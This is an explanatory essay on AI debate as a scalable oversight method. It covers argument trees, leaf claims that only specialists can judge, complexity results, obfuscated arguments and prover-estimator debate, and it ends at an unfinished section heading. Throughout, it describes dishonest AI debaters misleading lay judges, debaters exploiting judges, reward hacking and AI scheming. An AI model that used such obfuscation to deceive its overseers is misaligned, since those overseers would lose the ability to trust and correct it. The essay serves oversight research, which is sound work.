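# How often argument trees end in claims only specialists can judge

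## Argument trees and what makes a claim expert-only

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than their supervisors. Developers train many systems on human feedback, making answers that people rate highly more likely. This works only while the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. According to *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), they may lack the knowledge (whether an injury amounts to malpractice can depend on details of both medicine and law), or the task may take more computation than a person can do, as with designing the best transit system. *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of research at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, compares this to paying a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson, which rewards lazy and incorrect answers.

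Some proposals therefore ask the human to judge something smaller than the whole answer. An argument tree consists of a claim, the subclaims that support it, the subclaims that support those, and so on. A leaf claim is one that nobody breaks down further, so the judge has to accept or reject it as it stands. A person who can judge the leaves, and can see that each claim follows from the ones beneath it, has grounds for accepting a conclusion they couldn't have judged as a whole. The approach fails if only specialists can judge the leaves.

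### How a debate uses the tree

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the procedure that most of this research follows. Two AI debaters each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and training rewards winning. The proposal rests on the empirical claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If the claim holds, telling the truth should be the winning strategy.

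"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Neither raises other points, such as the beaches. The full reason for the right answer is the whole tree of points and counterpoints, which is too large to show to anyone. But a strong opponent will attack the weakest part of the case, so the path that two strong opponents take down the tree is evidence about the branches they left alone.

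The debaters choose which path to follow because the judge is badly placed to choose. Beth Barnes, one of the OpenAI researchers, told Filan, the host of the podcast AXRP, that a listener who hears two physicists each allege a flaw in the other's argument cannot tell which allegation to pursue, though the physicists know. Under one version of the rules, a debater gives up a small part of the score for the right to choose and recovers it by exposing a real flaw.

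Debate is now also a training method. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), researchers used it to train a model, with a weaker model as judge, and found that this reduced reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task well. They still expect debaters to learn to exploit the judge unless further measures restrict them.

### Counting primes and melting icebergs

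The OpenAI team specified how a debate moves down the tree. In each round, both debaters support their positions with two to four short claims and raise objections to their opponent's claims. A debater can concede an objection or challenge it, and one challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round. When the debaters reach a depth limit or have no challenged objections left, the judge decides the last round, and that verdict decides the whole debate. The leaf claim on which the debate ends is its contested leaf.

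Barnes and colleagues illustrate the rules with a false claim about prime numbers. The dishonest debater claims that there are 9 primes up to 20. The honest debater objects, since there are 8 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19). Four of these lie between 11 and 20, so the dishonest debater defends the total of 9 by claiming that there are 5 primes up to 10. The honest debater objects again, since there are 4. Three of these are no greater than 5, so the false total now requires 2 primes from 6 to 10. The honest debater answers that there is only one. The judge can check these five numbers, find that only 7 is prime, and give the honest debater the win.

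If "between 5 and 10" includes 5, the claim of two primes is true, but then 5 counts in both halves of the range and the halves no longer add up to the total. To stop the opponent from exploiting this ambiguity, the honest debater uses cross-examination, which means questioning a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, before the opponent knew where the argument would go. The copy answers that the range starts above 5, so the claim is false.

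The method scales well because each round halves the disputed range, so 60 rounds reduce about a quintillion numbers to one. Irving and colleagues describe it for all numbers up to 2^n. The judge adds, subtracts, and checks a single number at the end.

A leaf from the same team's physics debates is less clear-cut. An iceberg with a large air bubble inside it floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argues that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. Suppose the debate comes down to the claim that the displacement increases. A floating body displaces its own weight of water, and the air weighs almost nothing, so the total displacement hardly changes. Yet more of the ice ends up below the waterline. A judge with no physics may not know the principle, and may not see how more of the ice can be underwater when the displacement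 has hardly changed.

### Three kinds of leaf claim

A judge can settle some leaf claims on sight from common knowledge. A claim is source-checkable if a lay judge, with no training in the field, can settle it with a quotation, a lookup or a calculation. A claim is expert-only if specialists can settle it but a careful lay judge cannot, within the time and with the sources allowed. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* argues that debate is useful only if there are some facts that the judge can look up or recognise once a debater presents them. Debate is useless when there are no such facts, as with a coin flip that only the debaters saw.

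A single inquiry can contain all of these. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a researcher who asks whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The researcher plans to collect studies, keep only randomised trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks, drop any with clear methodological flaws, and pool the rest. It is common knowledge that students who have learned more tend to do better in exams. The claim that a given trial lasted eight weeks is source-checkable, because the trial's report gives the figure. The claim that the trial has no clear methodological flaw is often expert-only, because a lay reader might notice a missing control group but overlook a serious problem in how the researchers handled students who dropped out.

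The same claim can change kind when the judge, the time or the tools change. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, offer a simple model of how reliably a person carries out a check:

c = f(e, ξ) × exp(−ℓ / r(ξ))

Here c is a lower bound on the probability that the person does the check correctly, e is the effort they spend on it, and ξ is their combined expertise and access to tools. The cognitive load ℓ is the amount of material they must read and keep in mind. The function f lies between 0 and 1 and never falls as effort or expertise increases. The scale r also never falls as expertise increases. Zhang and colleagues present the formula as an illustration and do not fit it to data.

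On this model, c cannot exceed exp(−ℓ/r) however much effort the judge puts in, because f cannot exceed 1. For a check with a load of 2, the ceiling is about 14% for a judge with r = 1 and about 82% for a judge with r = 10. Extra time therefore helps only up to a point, after which the judge needs more expertise or better tools. In real life, people can also gain expertise if they have enough time, and a layperson with several free years can become a physicist. Very few claims would therefore count as expert-only under a definition without a time limit. The OpenAI team aimed for verdicts within ten minutes.

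Tools can make a claim much easier to judge. For example, a computer can easily check whether a 600-digit number is prime, which is impractical by hand. A proof assistant, a program that checks formal proofs exactly, lets a lay judge rely on a step that would otherwise take a mathematician to verify. But the formal theorem can differ from the claim in ordinary language, and it may take a mathematician to notice.

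Whether a claim is expert-only depends just as much on the available sources. *Debate update*, a 2020 follow-up by Barnes and Christiano, shows part of an honest argument about icebergs that includes a claim the honest debater would probably have lost, because nobody had thought hard enough about which Wikipedia quotations could support it. The remedy was to rebuild that part of the argument from the forces on the ice. The physics was sound throughout, and a suitable sentence in an encyclopaedia could have made the claim source-checkable.

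### Information gaps and skill gaps

Debaters can have two kinds of advantage over a judge. In an information gap, they have read something the judge has not. In a skill gap, they understand a subject that the judge does not. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, built tasks with each kind of gap and used AI models as judges. In some tasks, the debaters had an article, while the judge saw only the passages they quoted and could use a tool to check that the quotations were genuine. In others, everyone had the same question and two possible answers, and the debaters' only advantage was that they were stronger models.

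A quotation can close an information gap because the judge can read the decisive passage, which makes the leaf source-checkable. Expert-only claims arise from a skill gap, where the judge may have every relevant page open and still be unable to tell who is right. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that much of the experimental record concerns judges who lack decisive evidence. Good results in those experiments are therefore weak evidence about specialist subjects.

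The two gaps are not always easy to tell apart. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited human judges from outside the relevant fields and gave the debaters no privileged access to the right answers. But one of their topics depends on whether supersonic passenger aircraft ever existed, which a judge may not know but could quickly look up in an encyclopaedia.

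### Wrong verdicts with other causes

A lay judge can get a technical question wrong even when the contested leaf isn't expert-only. A useful test is to imagine a specialist judging the same words under the same limits. If the specialist would also be stuck, or if a more careful layperson would have got it right, the mistake has another cause.

Neither specialists nor laypeople can judge a claim whose wording is unclear. Barnes and colleagues give the iceberg as an example of ambiguity. "The displacement due to the iceberg" can cover the ice alone or the ice and the air, and it can mean the volume below the waterline or the water that the iceberg's weight pushes aside. Even a physicist would have to ask which meaning was intended. A dishonest debater can defend the claim under one meaning and draw the conclusion from another. Barnes and colleagues regard volume and displacement as fairly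 straightforward ideas that a judge can understand, so the leaf may be source-checkable once cross-examination has settled the wording.

An obfuscated argument is a long argument that both debaters know is wrong, although neither can find the faulty step. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a very large composite number that nobody knows how to factor. The dishonest debater picks a suitable number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but an honest debater who could reliably tell which one could also factor the number. Claims like these are not expert-only, because specialists cannot judge them either.

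Judges can also fail to pay attention. The OpenAI team found that crowdworkers tried to finish as fast as possible, and later introduced a screening test that admitted people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. Those who passed were attentive but had gaps in their physics knowledge, so they are much better suited than unscreened workers to showing which claims laypeople can't judge.

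### Three meanings of "how often"

"How often argument trees end in expert-only claims" can refer to three quantities. One is the share of all leaves that are expert-only. This share matters most for methods that answer every leaf, such as iterated amplification, in which people break a question into easier subquestions and a model learns to imitate the whole process.

A debate puts very few leaves of the argument tree before the judge. In the basic protocol of *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, one debater writes out an entire computation, the other points to a single step as wrong, and a human makes at most one judgment to decide the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) develops a measure of the minimum number of bits of the transcript that a verifier must inspect to decide correctly, and finds that this number can be very small. The trees themselves are large.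 Barnes and Christiano drew up two honest arguments for physics problems, and each had about 30 claims with less than half the tree written out.

For debate, the share of expert-only claims among contested leaves matters more than their share among all leaves. Under the 2019 rules, the judge may take as true anything both debaters accept, so an expert-only leaf does no harm unless someone disputes it. But a debater defending a false answer gains most by disputing the claims the judge cannot check. To be conservative, the OpenAI team let the dishonest debater choose which challenged objection to pursue. An honest debater given that choice would steer towards claims the judge can check. The expert-only share can therefore be higher or lower among contested leaves than among all leaves, depending on the rules and the debaters' skill.

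The remaining quantity is the share of questions that cannot be settled without at least one expert-only claim. A question belongs in this group if every adequate argument for the right answer contains such a claim, even just one among hundreds of leaves. Most questions allow more than one argument, so a question whose textbook answer is full of specialist steps stays out of the group if someone finds an argument that avoids them. In one OpenAI debate, about how far water squirts from two pipes, the dishonest debater used the Bernoulli principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, and the honest debater could not find the error. A shorter argument also supported the honest answer: without friction the two jets must reach equally far, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. A lay judge can look up whether perpetual motion is possible.

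## The view that large questions can be broken down to claims a layperson can settle

Supporters of this view accept that a layperson cannot judge a specialist's conclusion directly. They argue that a large question is hard mainly because its answer has many steps, and that capable debaters can keep dividing those steps until a layperson could check any one of them. They also argue that competition between the debaters leads the judge to the step that matters.

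### Why one path can be enough

Irving and colleagues compare debate to the board game Go. A novice can't tell whether a champion's move is good. But if the champion plays the rest of the game against another champion, the novice can tell who won just by knowing the rules and counting the score. The result is good evidence about the original move, just as one path down an argument tree is evidence about the other branches.

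The judge should not stop a debate as soon as they feel sure. In the holiday example, a judge who stopped early would have chosen Bali without remembering the passport. The debate ends when the losing debater no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) give an example from programming in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One debater, the programmer, writes a large change to a program, and the other, the reviewer, claims that one function returns a wrong value. The programmer traces through the function, and the reviewer disputes a single call to a library (ready-made code the program uses). The programmer cites the library's documentation, the reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version, and the judge looks up the version number. This leaf is source-checkable, although few laypeople could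 have reviewed the program.

### The complexity result

Irving and colleagues support the argument with a theorem. They replace the human judge with a polynomial-time computer program, one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. They also assume the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly.

Without help, this judge can answer only the questions it could work out alone, a class called P. If an AI system may offer a solution for the judge to check, the class grows to NP. For example, finding the factors of a large number is hard, but multiplying them to check the answer is easy. If an opponent may then reply, the judge can settle questions of the form "is there a statement that survives every reply?" Each further turn adds a layer:

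∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

Here q is the question, the x's are the debaters' statements, H is the judge's verdict, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". If the number of turns can also grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. These include perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on the number of turns.

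They also include simulating a physical system for an exponential number of steps. As in the prime-counting example, the debaters halve the disputed stretch in each round until they disagree about a single step. The method works only if the simulation involves no chance. Otherwise a dishonest debater can choose the random events so that every step is plausible but the overall outcome is extremely improbable. The judge could then be right about every leaf and still accept a misleading conclusion.

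Barnes and colleagues later reported that cross-examination extends the result from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long.

Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and do not expect real AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE. They take it to show that, in theory, a weak judge need not limit what a system can learn. Their one experiment used an image classifier as the judge. Two debaters saw a handwritten digit, argued for different digits, and revealed six of the image's pixels. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels, and 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose the pixels and the dishonest debater had to name a false digit at the start. But the debaters could not fake a pixel, and the researchers had trained the classifier to read this kind of evidence. The experiment therefore tested debate with a judge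 that had less information than the debaters but could already evaluate the claims at the leaves.

### The factored cognition hypothesis

The theorem is useful for human judges only if the argument trees for important questions end in claims that humans can judge. The factored cognition hypothesis is that they do, and that for any knowledge a model has, there is some argument, perhaps a huge one, in which a human can follow every step.

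Barnes and Christiano describe the hope behind this idea. A model may have learned a clever way of representing a problem that would take exponentially many steps to spell out in human terms, but the debaters would unpack only the parts they disputed. Barnes and Christiano thought it plausible that a substantial proportion of what a model knows has an argument of this kind, although they came to doubt that debaters could search such large arguments for errors.

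*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives a general reason to believe the hypothesis. According to the extended Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine, a very simple model of a computer, can simulate any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. Everything an AI model does is a computation, and so is human judgement. It should therefore be possible to reproduce anything an AI model works out in steps small enough for a human, with at most a polynomial increase in the number of steps.

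That increase can still be enormous. If a human needs the cube of the model's number of steps, 10,000 steps become a trillion. The post concedes that the human version may be far too long to produce, for example because the model relies on quick rules of thumb learned from all its training data.

The argument also has a gap, because a lay judge can confirm in human-sized steps that a model calculated its answer correctly without establishing that the answer is true. Suppose a neural network diagnoses a patient. The judge can check that the network multiplied two numbers correctly, and in principle could check every other operation the same way. But these checks establish only that the network gives this diagnosis. To conclude that the patient has the disease, the judge needs a reason to trust the network, and that reason may be a claim only experts can judge.

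### The judge as an oracle

Later theorists model human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers a yes-or-no question in a single step. This lets them count the human's answers separately from the machine's work. Suppose a plan written in ordinary language takes T steps, each of which may need a human judgement. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* reports a proof that a debate can reach the same result with a number of human judgements that does not grow with T. The honest debater's work exceeds the original computation by at most a logarithmic factor. In the caffeine review, a human would judge only the one trial that the debaters disputed.

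*Debate is efficient with your time* counts the bits that the judge reads and calls the minimum needed for a problem its debate query complexity. One debater writes out the result of every elementary operation, or gate, in a computation. The opponent writes down the address of a gate with a wrong result. The judge reads the address, the gate's claimed output and its two inputs, and checks that one operation. For a computation with s gates, the judge reads log₂(s) + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million gates.

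The paper's main theorem is that, for any question an efficient debate can decide, the number of bits the judge reads need only grow with the logarithm of the input's length. No protocol can do much better when every part of the input matters, because a judge who reads k bits can consult only about 2^k different places across all possible debates.

Twenty-three bits are less data than three typed letters, and they are not 23 claims for a human to weigh. The judge only applies a rule such as "the output is 1 if both inputs are 1", which almost any layperson could do. The paper leaves open how many queries a debate would need if it also had to consult human values.

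### Arguments that the debaters cannot search

The bit-counting result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Real debaters have limits, so a dishonest one can win with an obfuscated argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate for this situation. The prover breaks a claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives each one a probability. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability looks wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down further. A human judges the last subclaim. For example, the estimator might give it 60% and the prover might call that too low. If the human then judges the subclaim true, the prover gains 0.4 and the estimator loses 0.4. If the human judges it false, the prover loses 0.6. Earlier rounds carry smaller rewards for exposing inconsistent estimates.

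The estimator never has to find the false subclaim. If one of 100 subclaims is false and nobody can tell which, the estimator gives each a 1% chance of being false. Whichever one the prover picks, the estimate is very probably off by only one percentage point, so the prover gains almost nothing by lying.

An honest prover needs to know the answers to the subclaims and have a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε, changing each subclaim's answer with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. Suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two-thirds do. To overturn the conclusion, a sixth of all studies would have to be wrong, which is a quarter of the supporting ones, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs all of its 100 subclaims to be true, ρ is 100. The protocol rejects arguments that are too unstable, even correct ones. The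 original 2025 version's definition of stability made the main theorem wrong, and three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the error.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) covers the same class of problems with simpler rules. Alice breaks a claim down and answers each subclaim. If Bob shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, she loses. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random for further debate, with odds that depend on the structure of the argument. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim, when only a minority do. At least 17 of her 66 must be false, so a random pick finds a false one about a quarter of the time. If she says that only 50 papers support it, one false paper would overturn the majority. Bob would have to check all 50, so the rules make Alice lose.

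In a tree with d levels, one debate catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρ^d. If ρ = 4 and each claim splits into 99 subclaims over three levels, the tree has 970,299 leaves. One debate then catches a lie with probability at least 1 in 64, and about 190 debates catch one with 95% probability. This guarantee holds for each question, whereas the prover-estimator guarantee holds only on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do substantially better on such a tree.

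### What the proofs assume about the judge

These results put an upper limit on how many human judgements a debate needs, and assume that the judgements are right. Li and colleagues define the true answer to a leaf claim as the oracle's answer. The proofs therefore show that a debate can reach the conclusion that would follow if the judge answered every leaf. If the judge has a mistaken belief about displacement, the debate will efficiently reach whatever follows from that mistake. The proofs don't show how many leaves only experts can judge.

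The oracle does not have to be a layperson either. In the caffeine example, the model predicts what a human expert would say about each trial. Li and colleagues' example includes subclaims that a published paper is correct, and judging that often takes a specialist. The proofs would still hold if a panel of professors answered every query.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (*How to Avoid Debate*, 2026) allow for some wrong answers. They drop the second debater and have the judge spot-check a single AI system. One of their protocols needs on the order of 1/ε human judgements, if changing a share ε of the human answers would not change the conclusion. They argue that conclusions based on human judgement should have this property anyway, since people make mistakes, and they suggest asking several people and taking the majority answer.

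A majority vote corrects careless slips, but it can make errors more likely on claims only experts can judge. If 11 people each have an independent 70% chance of being right, the majority is right about 92% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, because the false answer sounds better to a layperson, the majority is right only about 25% of the time.

A low share of expert-only claims would not be enough on its own to make the verdicts reliable, because a few such claims in the right places can also defeat these protocols. In the example with 99 papers, if the judge would wrongly accept the 17 false ones, Alice can lie safely however many times Bob picks at random. With three such levels, she needs 17 × 17 × 17 = 4,913 false leaves that the judge would accept, or about half of one per cent of the tree, though she may not be able to arrange a real argument so conveniently. Brown-Cohen and colleagues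 list systematic errors in human judgement among the problems that future protocols should address.

### Concepts the judge does not understand

Irving and colleagues raised the problem themselves in 2018. They imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. One debater alleges that the first mistake is a lemma on page 1,729. The dispute might come down to whether a certain "free functor" is unique. Both debaters accept that it is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique. A judge who doesn't know what these terms mean can still see that the conclusion follows. The debater who alleged the mistake can't go on to dispute the accepted claims one after another, because that debater has already committed to where the first mistake is.

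Irving and colleagues expect this example to leave readers uneasy. The example works because the judge can follow the form of the inference without understanding its content. They warn that sophisticated arguments will depend on concepts the judge cannot understand, and that people routinely reason with such concepts in ways nobody can formalise. An argument may also rely on an unfamiliar method of reasoning, and it might be impossible to convince the judge that the method is sound.

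They reply that a sufficiently sophisticated judge could overcome these difficulties under simple conditions, as the complexity result suggests, though they acknowledge that this may not carry over to powerful but informal reasoning. When a question is too hard, they want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified, because they consider honest ignorance acceptable, whereas successful lies could be disastrous.

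Irving and colleagues regard it as an empirical question whether humans are good enough judges. They proposed studying it through debates between people who have more time, information or expertise than the judge. Barnes and colleagues later ran such debates. They were already fairly confident that debate would work for formal mathematics and wanted to test fuzzier reasoning, so they chose physics puzzles that need little calculation.

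## The view that much expert knowledge cannot be broken down that far

The physics debates made two of the OpenAI researchers, Barnes and Christiano, less hopeful. By the end of 2020, they thought it too optimistic to expect debaters to break down a specialist's knowledge for a layperson. They believed that many important decisions rest on arguments too large, and too easily overturned by a single error, for anyone to check this way.

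### Why a specialist's reasons are shorter

Barnes and Christiano compare two groups of questions. In the first, a human expert has good reason to be 90% confident of the answer. In the second, the expert can also write, in a reasonable time, an argument that supports the answer with 90% confidence, and a layperson can understand and verify every step. They think the first group is much larger and explain why, but they did not count either group.

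Experts have concepts that shorten arguments. Suppose a block starts from rest, slides down a curved, frictionless chute and ends up 5 metres lower. Using the concept of energy, a physicist can ignore the shape of the chute and calculate the final speed in one line: v = √(2gh), or about 9.9 metres per second. Without that concept, the physicist would have to work out the force on the block at every point of the curve and add up the effects.

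A layperson can look up the formula and do the sum, but may not notice that the formula is wrong for a ball that rolls down the chute. Some of the energy goes into making the ball spin, so a solid ball reaches only about 8.4 metres per second. A physicist knows from practice to ask about spin.

An expert may also trust a concept because of experience and an intuitive sense of how to use it. In that case the expert has never derived the concept from simpler principles and may not be able to. Barnes and Christiano point out that even an honest debater may therefore have to give an argument that differs from their own reasoning. The debater must either justify any shortcuts to the judge or argue without them.

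An argument that keeps the specialist's concept may end in a claim only experts can judge, such as "energy is the right way to treat this problem". Avoiding the concept may leave only steps a layperson can judge, but far too many of them.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* models the second case with two oracles, one for human judgement and one for the rules of thumb an AI debater has learned. The debater's oracle can answer some questions to which the human oracle returns "I don't know". A cost function gives the number of human-sized steps needed to reproduce one of the debater's answers. If an argument has 1,000 steps and each takes 1,000 human-sized steps to reproduce, the lay version has a million steps. A debate could avoid writing most of them if one debater lists the 1,000 steps, the other disputes one, and the first expands only that one, for about 2,000 steps in all.

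There is no saving if the opponent can't find the faulty step, as happened in the debate about the two water pipes. The perpetual-motion argument showed which answer was right, but not where the Bernoulli argument went wrong. A long lay argument is therefore a problem mainly when experts can't use their own concepts to locate the faulty step.

The judge also needs to be more confident of each leaf claim when the argument is long. In Barnes and Christiano's two honest physics arguments, the debaters' probabilities for a leaf claim differed by at most about four percentage points (close to 100% against 96%). The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano considered probably unreasonable. If a conclusion needs 30 independent claims to be true, and the judge is 96% sure of each, the judge should be only about 29% sure of the conclusion.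 To be 90% sure of it, the judge would have to be about 99.6% sure of each claim. A layperson who can tell that a claim is probably true may still be unable to reach that level, so a claim that a layperson can judge well enough for a short argument may need an expert in a long one.

### Knowing by reasoning and knowing from examples

Barnes and Christiano hypothesise that there are broadly two ways to know something. One is step-by-step reasoning, as in logic or calculation. The other is learning from data and generalising, as when a birdwatcher who has seen thousands of birds names one at a glance. Debate checks step-by-step reasoning, but someone who knows something from many examples may have no steps to offer.

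In the discussion below their post, a reader suggested that the honest debater could counter an obfuscated argument by starting a new debate about whether the opponent's argument is of a suspicious kind. The reply was that a physicist may find such a suspicion hard to justify. They may only be able to say that they have done a lot of physics problems, that one approach feels as if it will get messy, and that another "feels cleaner". This could be the last claim on its branch, because the physicist can't support it any further. Another experienced physicist might well be able to judge it, but a layperson could not.

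Barnes gave Filan a similar example. One debater says that breaking a problem down by energy is more likely to give the right answer than breaking it down by forces, citing only what has worked on past problems. The other debater reports the opposite experience. In principle they could keep halving the set of past problems, as in the prime-counting debate, until they disagreed about a single one. But neither debater remembers how the rule did on each problem, because an efficient learner remembers the rule without the individual results behind it. If someone had recorded those results, the claim would be source-checkable.

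Knowledge from observation can be easy for a layperson to check. For example, Barnes and colleagues tried a question about the counterintuitive behaviour of slinkies, which are loosely coiled toy springs. Videos showed definitively what the springs do, but none of the debaters or experimenters could easily find a compelling explanation. The team decided to avoid such questions because it did not expect or require debate to work when a debater can say only "I don't know why, but I have empirical evidence".

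Anyone can check the claim about what the slinky does against its source by watching the video. Difficulty arises only if the judge wants an argument from physical principles. A physicist's feeling that an approach will get messy is harder to check, because it draws on experience with hundreds of problems that nobody recorded.

The team wanted questions that debaters could answer by understanding the problem. This was a sensible way to test debate, but it excluded much of the knowledge that Barnes and Christiano later found hard to supervise. The physics trials therefore can't show how often experts rely on that knowledge.

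### Putting experience into words

Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, describes a possible remedy that Christiano had proposed. Suppose some people have to label photographs of dogs but do not know the breeds. They have a set of labelled photographs in which every husky happens to stand on snow. A neural network trained on these might learn that a white background means "husky", and then fail on a husky standing on grass. The remedy is to search for the written instructions z that score highest on

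log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)

Here P(z) is how plausible a person finds the instructions in advance, and P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z) is the probability that a person following them would give photograph xᵢ its correct label yᵢ. "Huskies have white backgrounds" and "huskies are large, fluffy and look like wolves" fit the labelled photographs equally well, but people find the description of the dog more plausible, so it scores higher.

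The method would turn experience into a text that people can examine, and debaters could help a judge find the relevant parts. But Barnes doubts that text can convey every kind of knowledge with reasonable efficiency. A blind labeller would have to go through each image pixel by pixel and calculate where the edges are, so the instructions would be extremely long. The task becomes much more manageable if the labeller has a neural network with annotated parts that detect floppy ears, tails and fluffy coats.

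The blind labeller is in the same position as a lay judge who lacks a specialist's concepts. Dogs are also an easy case, because most people know what sort of feature distinguishes one breed from another. Barnes thinks it is much less clear how to help someone understand instructions about protein folding. A layperson would have little basis for saying which of two such instructions was more plausible, so that judgement could require an expert too.

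### Doubts about the argument

The experimental support for this view was weak when Barnes and Christiano proposed it. Barnes told Filan in 2021 that the team had not robustly shown that dishonest debaters can produce obfuscated arguments at will. It had constructed several and become pessimistic. Rohin Shah (2021), in *Complex and subtly incorrect arguments as an obstacle to debate*, was unsure whether the problem would matter in practice and thought that general techniques for making AI systems robust might deal with it.

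Human experts may also be a poor guide to AI debaters. Barnes suggested to Filan that people may discard their reasoning after using it because keeping it has rarely been useful. Debate training rewards a model for reasoning in ways it can explain, so the model might be able to give steps where a human expert has only a feeling. This would reduce the number of claims that rest on intuition, but it would help less with a rule that the model accepts only because it fitted a great many cases.

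### Judgements that specialists cannot settle either

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) extends the worry to claims that even specialists may be unable to settle. Its authors work at the UK's AI Security Institute and include Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the original debate proposal. They consider a plan in which AI systems do much of the research needed to estimate the probability that the next AI system is scheming, or covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective.

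Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on the answer. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria, but it can still be easy to supervise. For example, most people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though few could write down a rule for doing so. Bowkis and colleagues call a fuzzy task hard to supervise if human judgement of the result is systematically flawed.

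Bowkis and colleagues argue that breaking down a hard-to-supervise task can leave parts that are fuzzy too. One of their examples is how relevant an experiment on a model organism (an AI model built to study some behaviour) is to whether the next model is scheming. They expect experts to disagree about some subquestions, whereas most existing proposals depend on one person being able to answer each subquestion clearly and correctly.

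A claim is not expert-only if calling in a specialist would not give the judge a reliable answer. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Attempt To Solve Debate Will Not Work* describes a panel discussion about why people disagree over the risks of AI. Some people gave a lot of weight to a theoretical argument that AI will improve explosively. Others distrusted theoretical arguments and started from the observation that things rarely change very fast. None of them relied on a false fact or a fallacy. An argument tree could separate these two considerations, but someone would still have to decide how much weight to give each.

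Agreement among specialists doesn't prove that they can settle a claim. Bowkis and colleagues note that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium supposed to carry light waves, despite a lack of evidence. Someone surveying claims in 1880 might have classed the aether's existence as a question only physicists could settle. Showing that a claim is expert-only requires both agreement among specialists and an independent reason to think they are right, such as a later experiment.

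Some future arguments may be too hard for any human to follow. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that AI systems might rely on concepts alien to us, or on rules of thumb drawn from more data than a person could see. A person can understand every step of an obfuscated argument, but may not understand a step that relies on an alien concept. An AI developer can hire specialists to judge claims that only experts can assess, but this would not help with an argument that no specialist can follow.

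### Whether the parts are easier than the whole

Bowkis and colleagues also give the main reply to this pessimism, which is that breaking a task down is still useful as long as people can judge each part more reliably than the whole, even if some parts remain difficult. They consider it an open question how far this holds for AI alignment research.

In a debate, a lay judge must be able to assess each part of the argument, because a dishonest debater will try to end on the hardest one. Suppose the judge would be right about a whole question 60% of the time without a debate. The question splits into five claims, and the judge would be right about four of them 95% of the time and about the fifth 55% of the time. The average is 87%, but a debate that always ends on the fifth claim gives the right verdict only 55% of the time, which is worse than having no debate. If the judge has to assess all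 five claims, even 85% accuracy on each gives only about a 44% chance of getting them all right, assuming the errors are independent.

Combining the answers can require judgement too. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a model is not scheming. If each has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten depend on the same assumption, which has a 20% chance of being false, that chance rises to 20%. A lay judge might assess every paper correctly and still not see that they share an assumption. The claim that the papers are independent is then another leaf of the tree, and possibly one that only experts can judge.

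An experiment could help decide between the two views. Bowkis and colleagues propose using tasks that a specialist can supervise but a non-specialist can't, treating the specialist's verdict as the standard, and measuring how much different procedures help the non-specialist. To test the breakdown, researchers would also have to show non-specialists the leaf claims one at a time, have specialists judge the same claims under the same limits, and compare both sets of judgments with the non-specialists' answers to the whole question.

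The first view predicts that lay judges will match the specialists even on the hardest leaves as the tree gets deeper. On the second view, the specialists would reach claims that they can defend only from experience, or the tree would grow too large for them to find errors in it. The questions would have to include some that experts answer from experience, because choosing only questions with clear explanations would favour the first view. For judgements on which experts disagree, Bowkis and colleagues suggest using completed research as another source of answers, if it is too recent for the AI system to have learned the results in training.

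## The view that specialist claims can be settled without a layperson checking them

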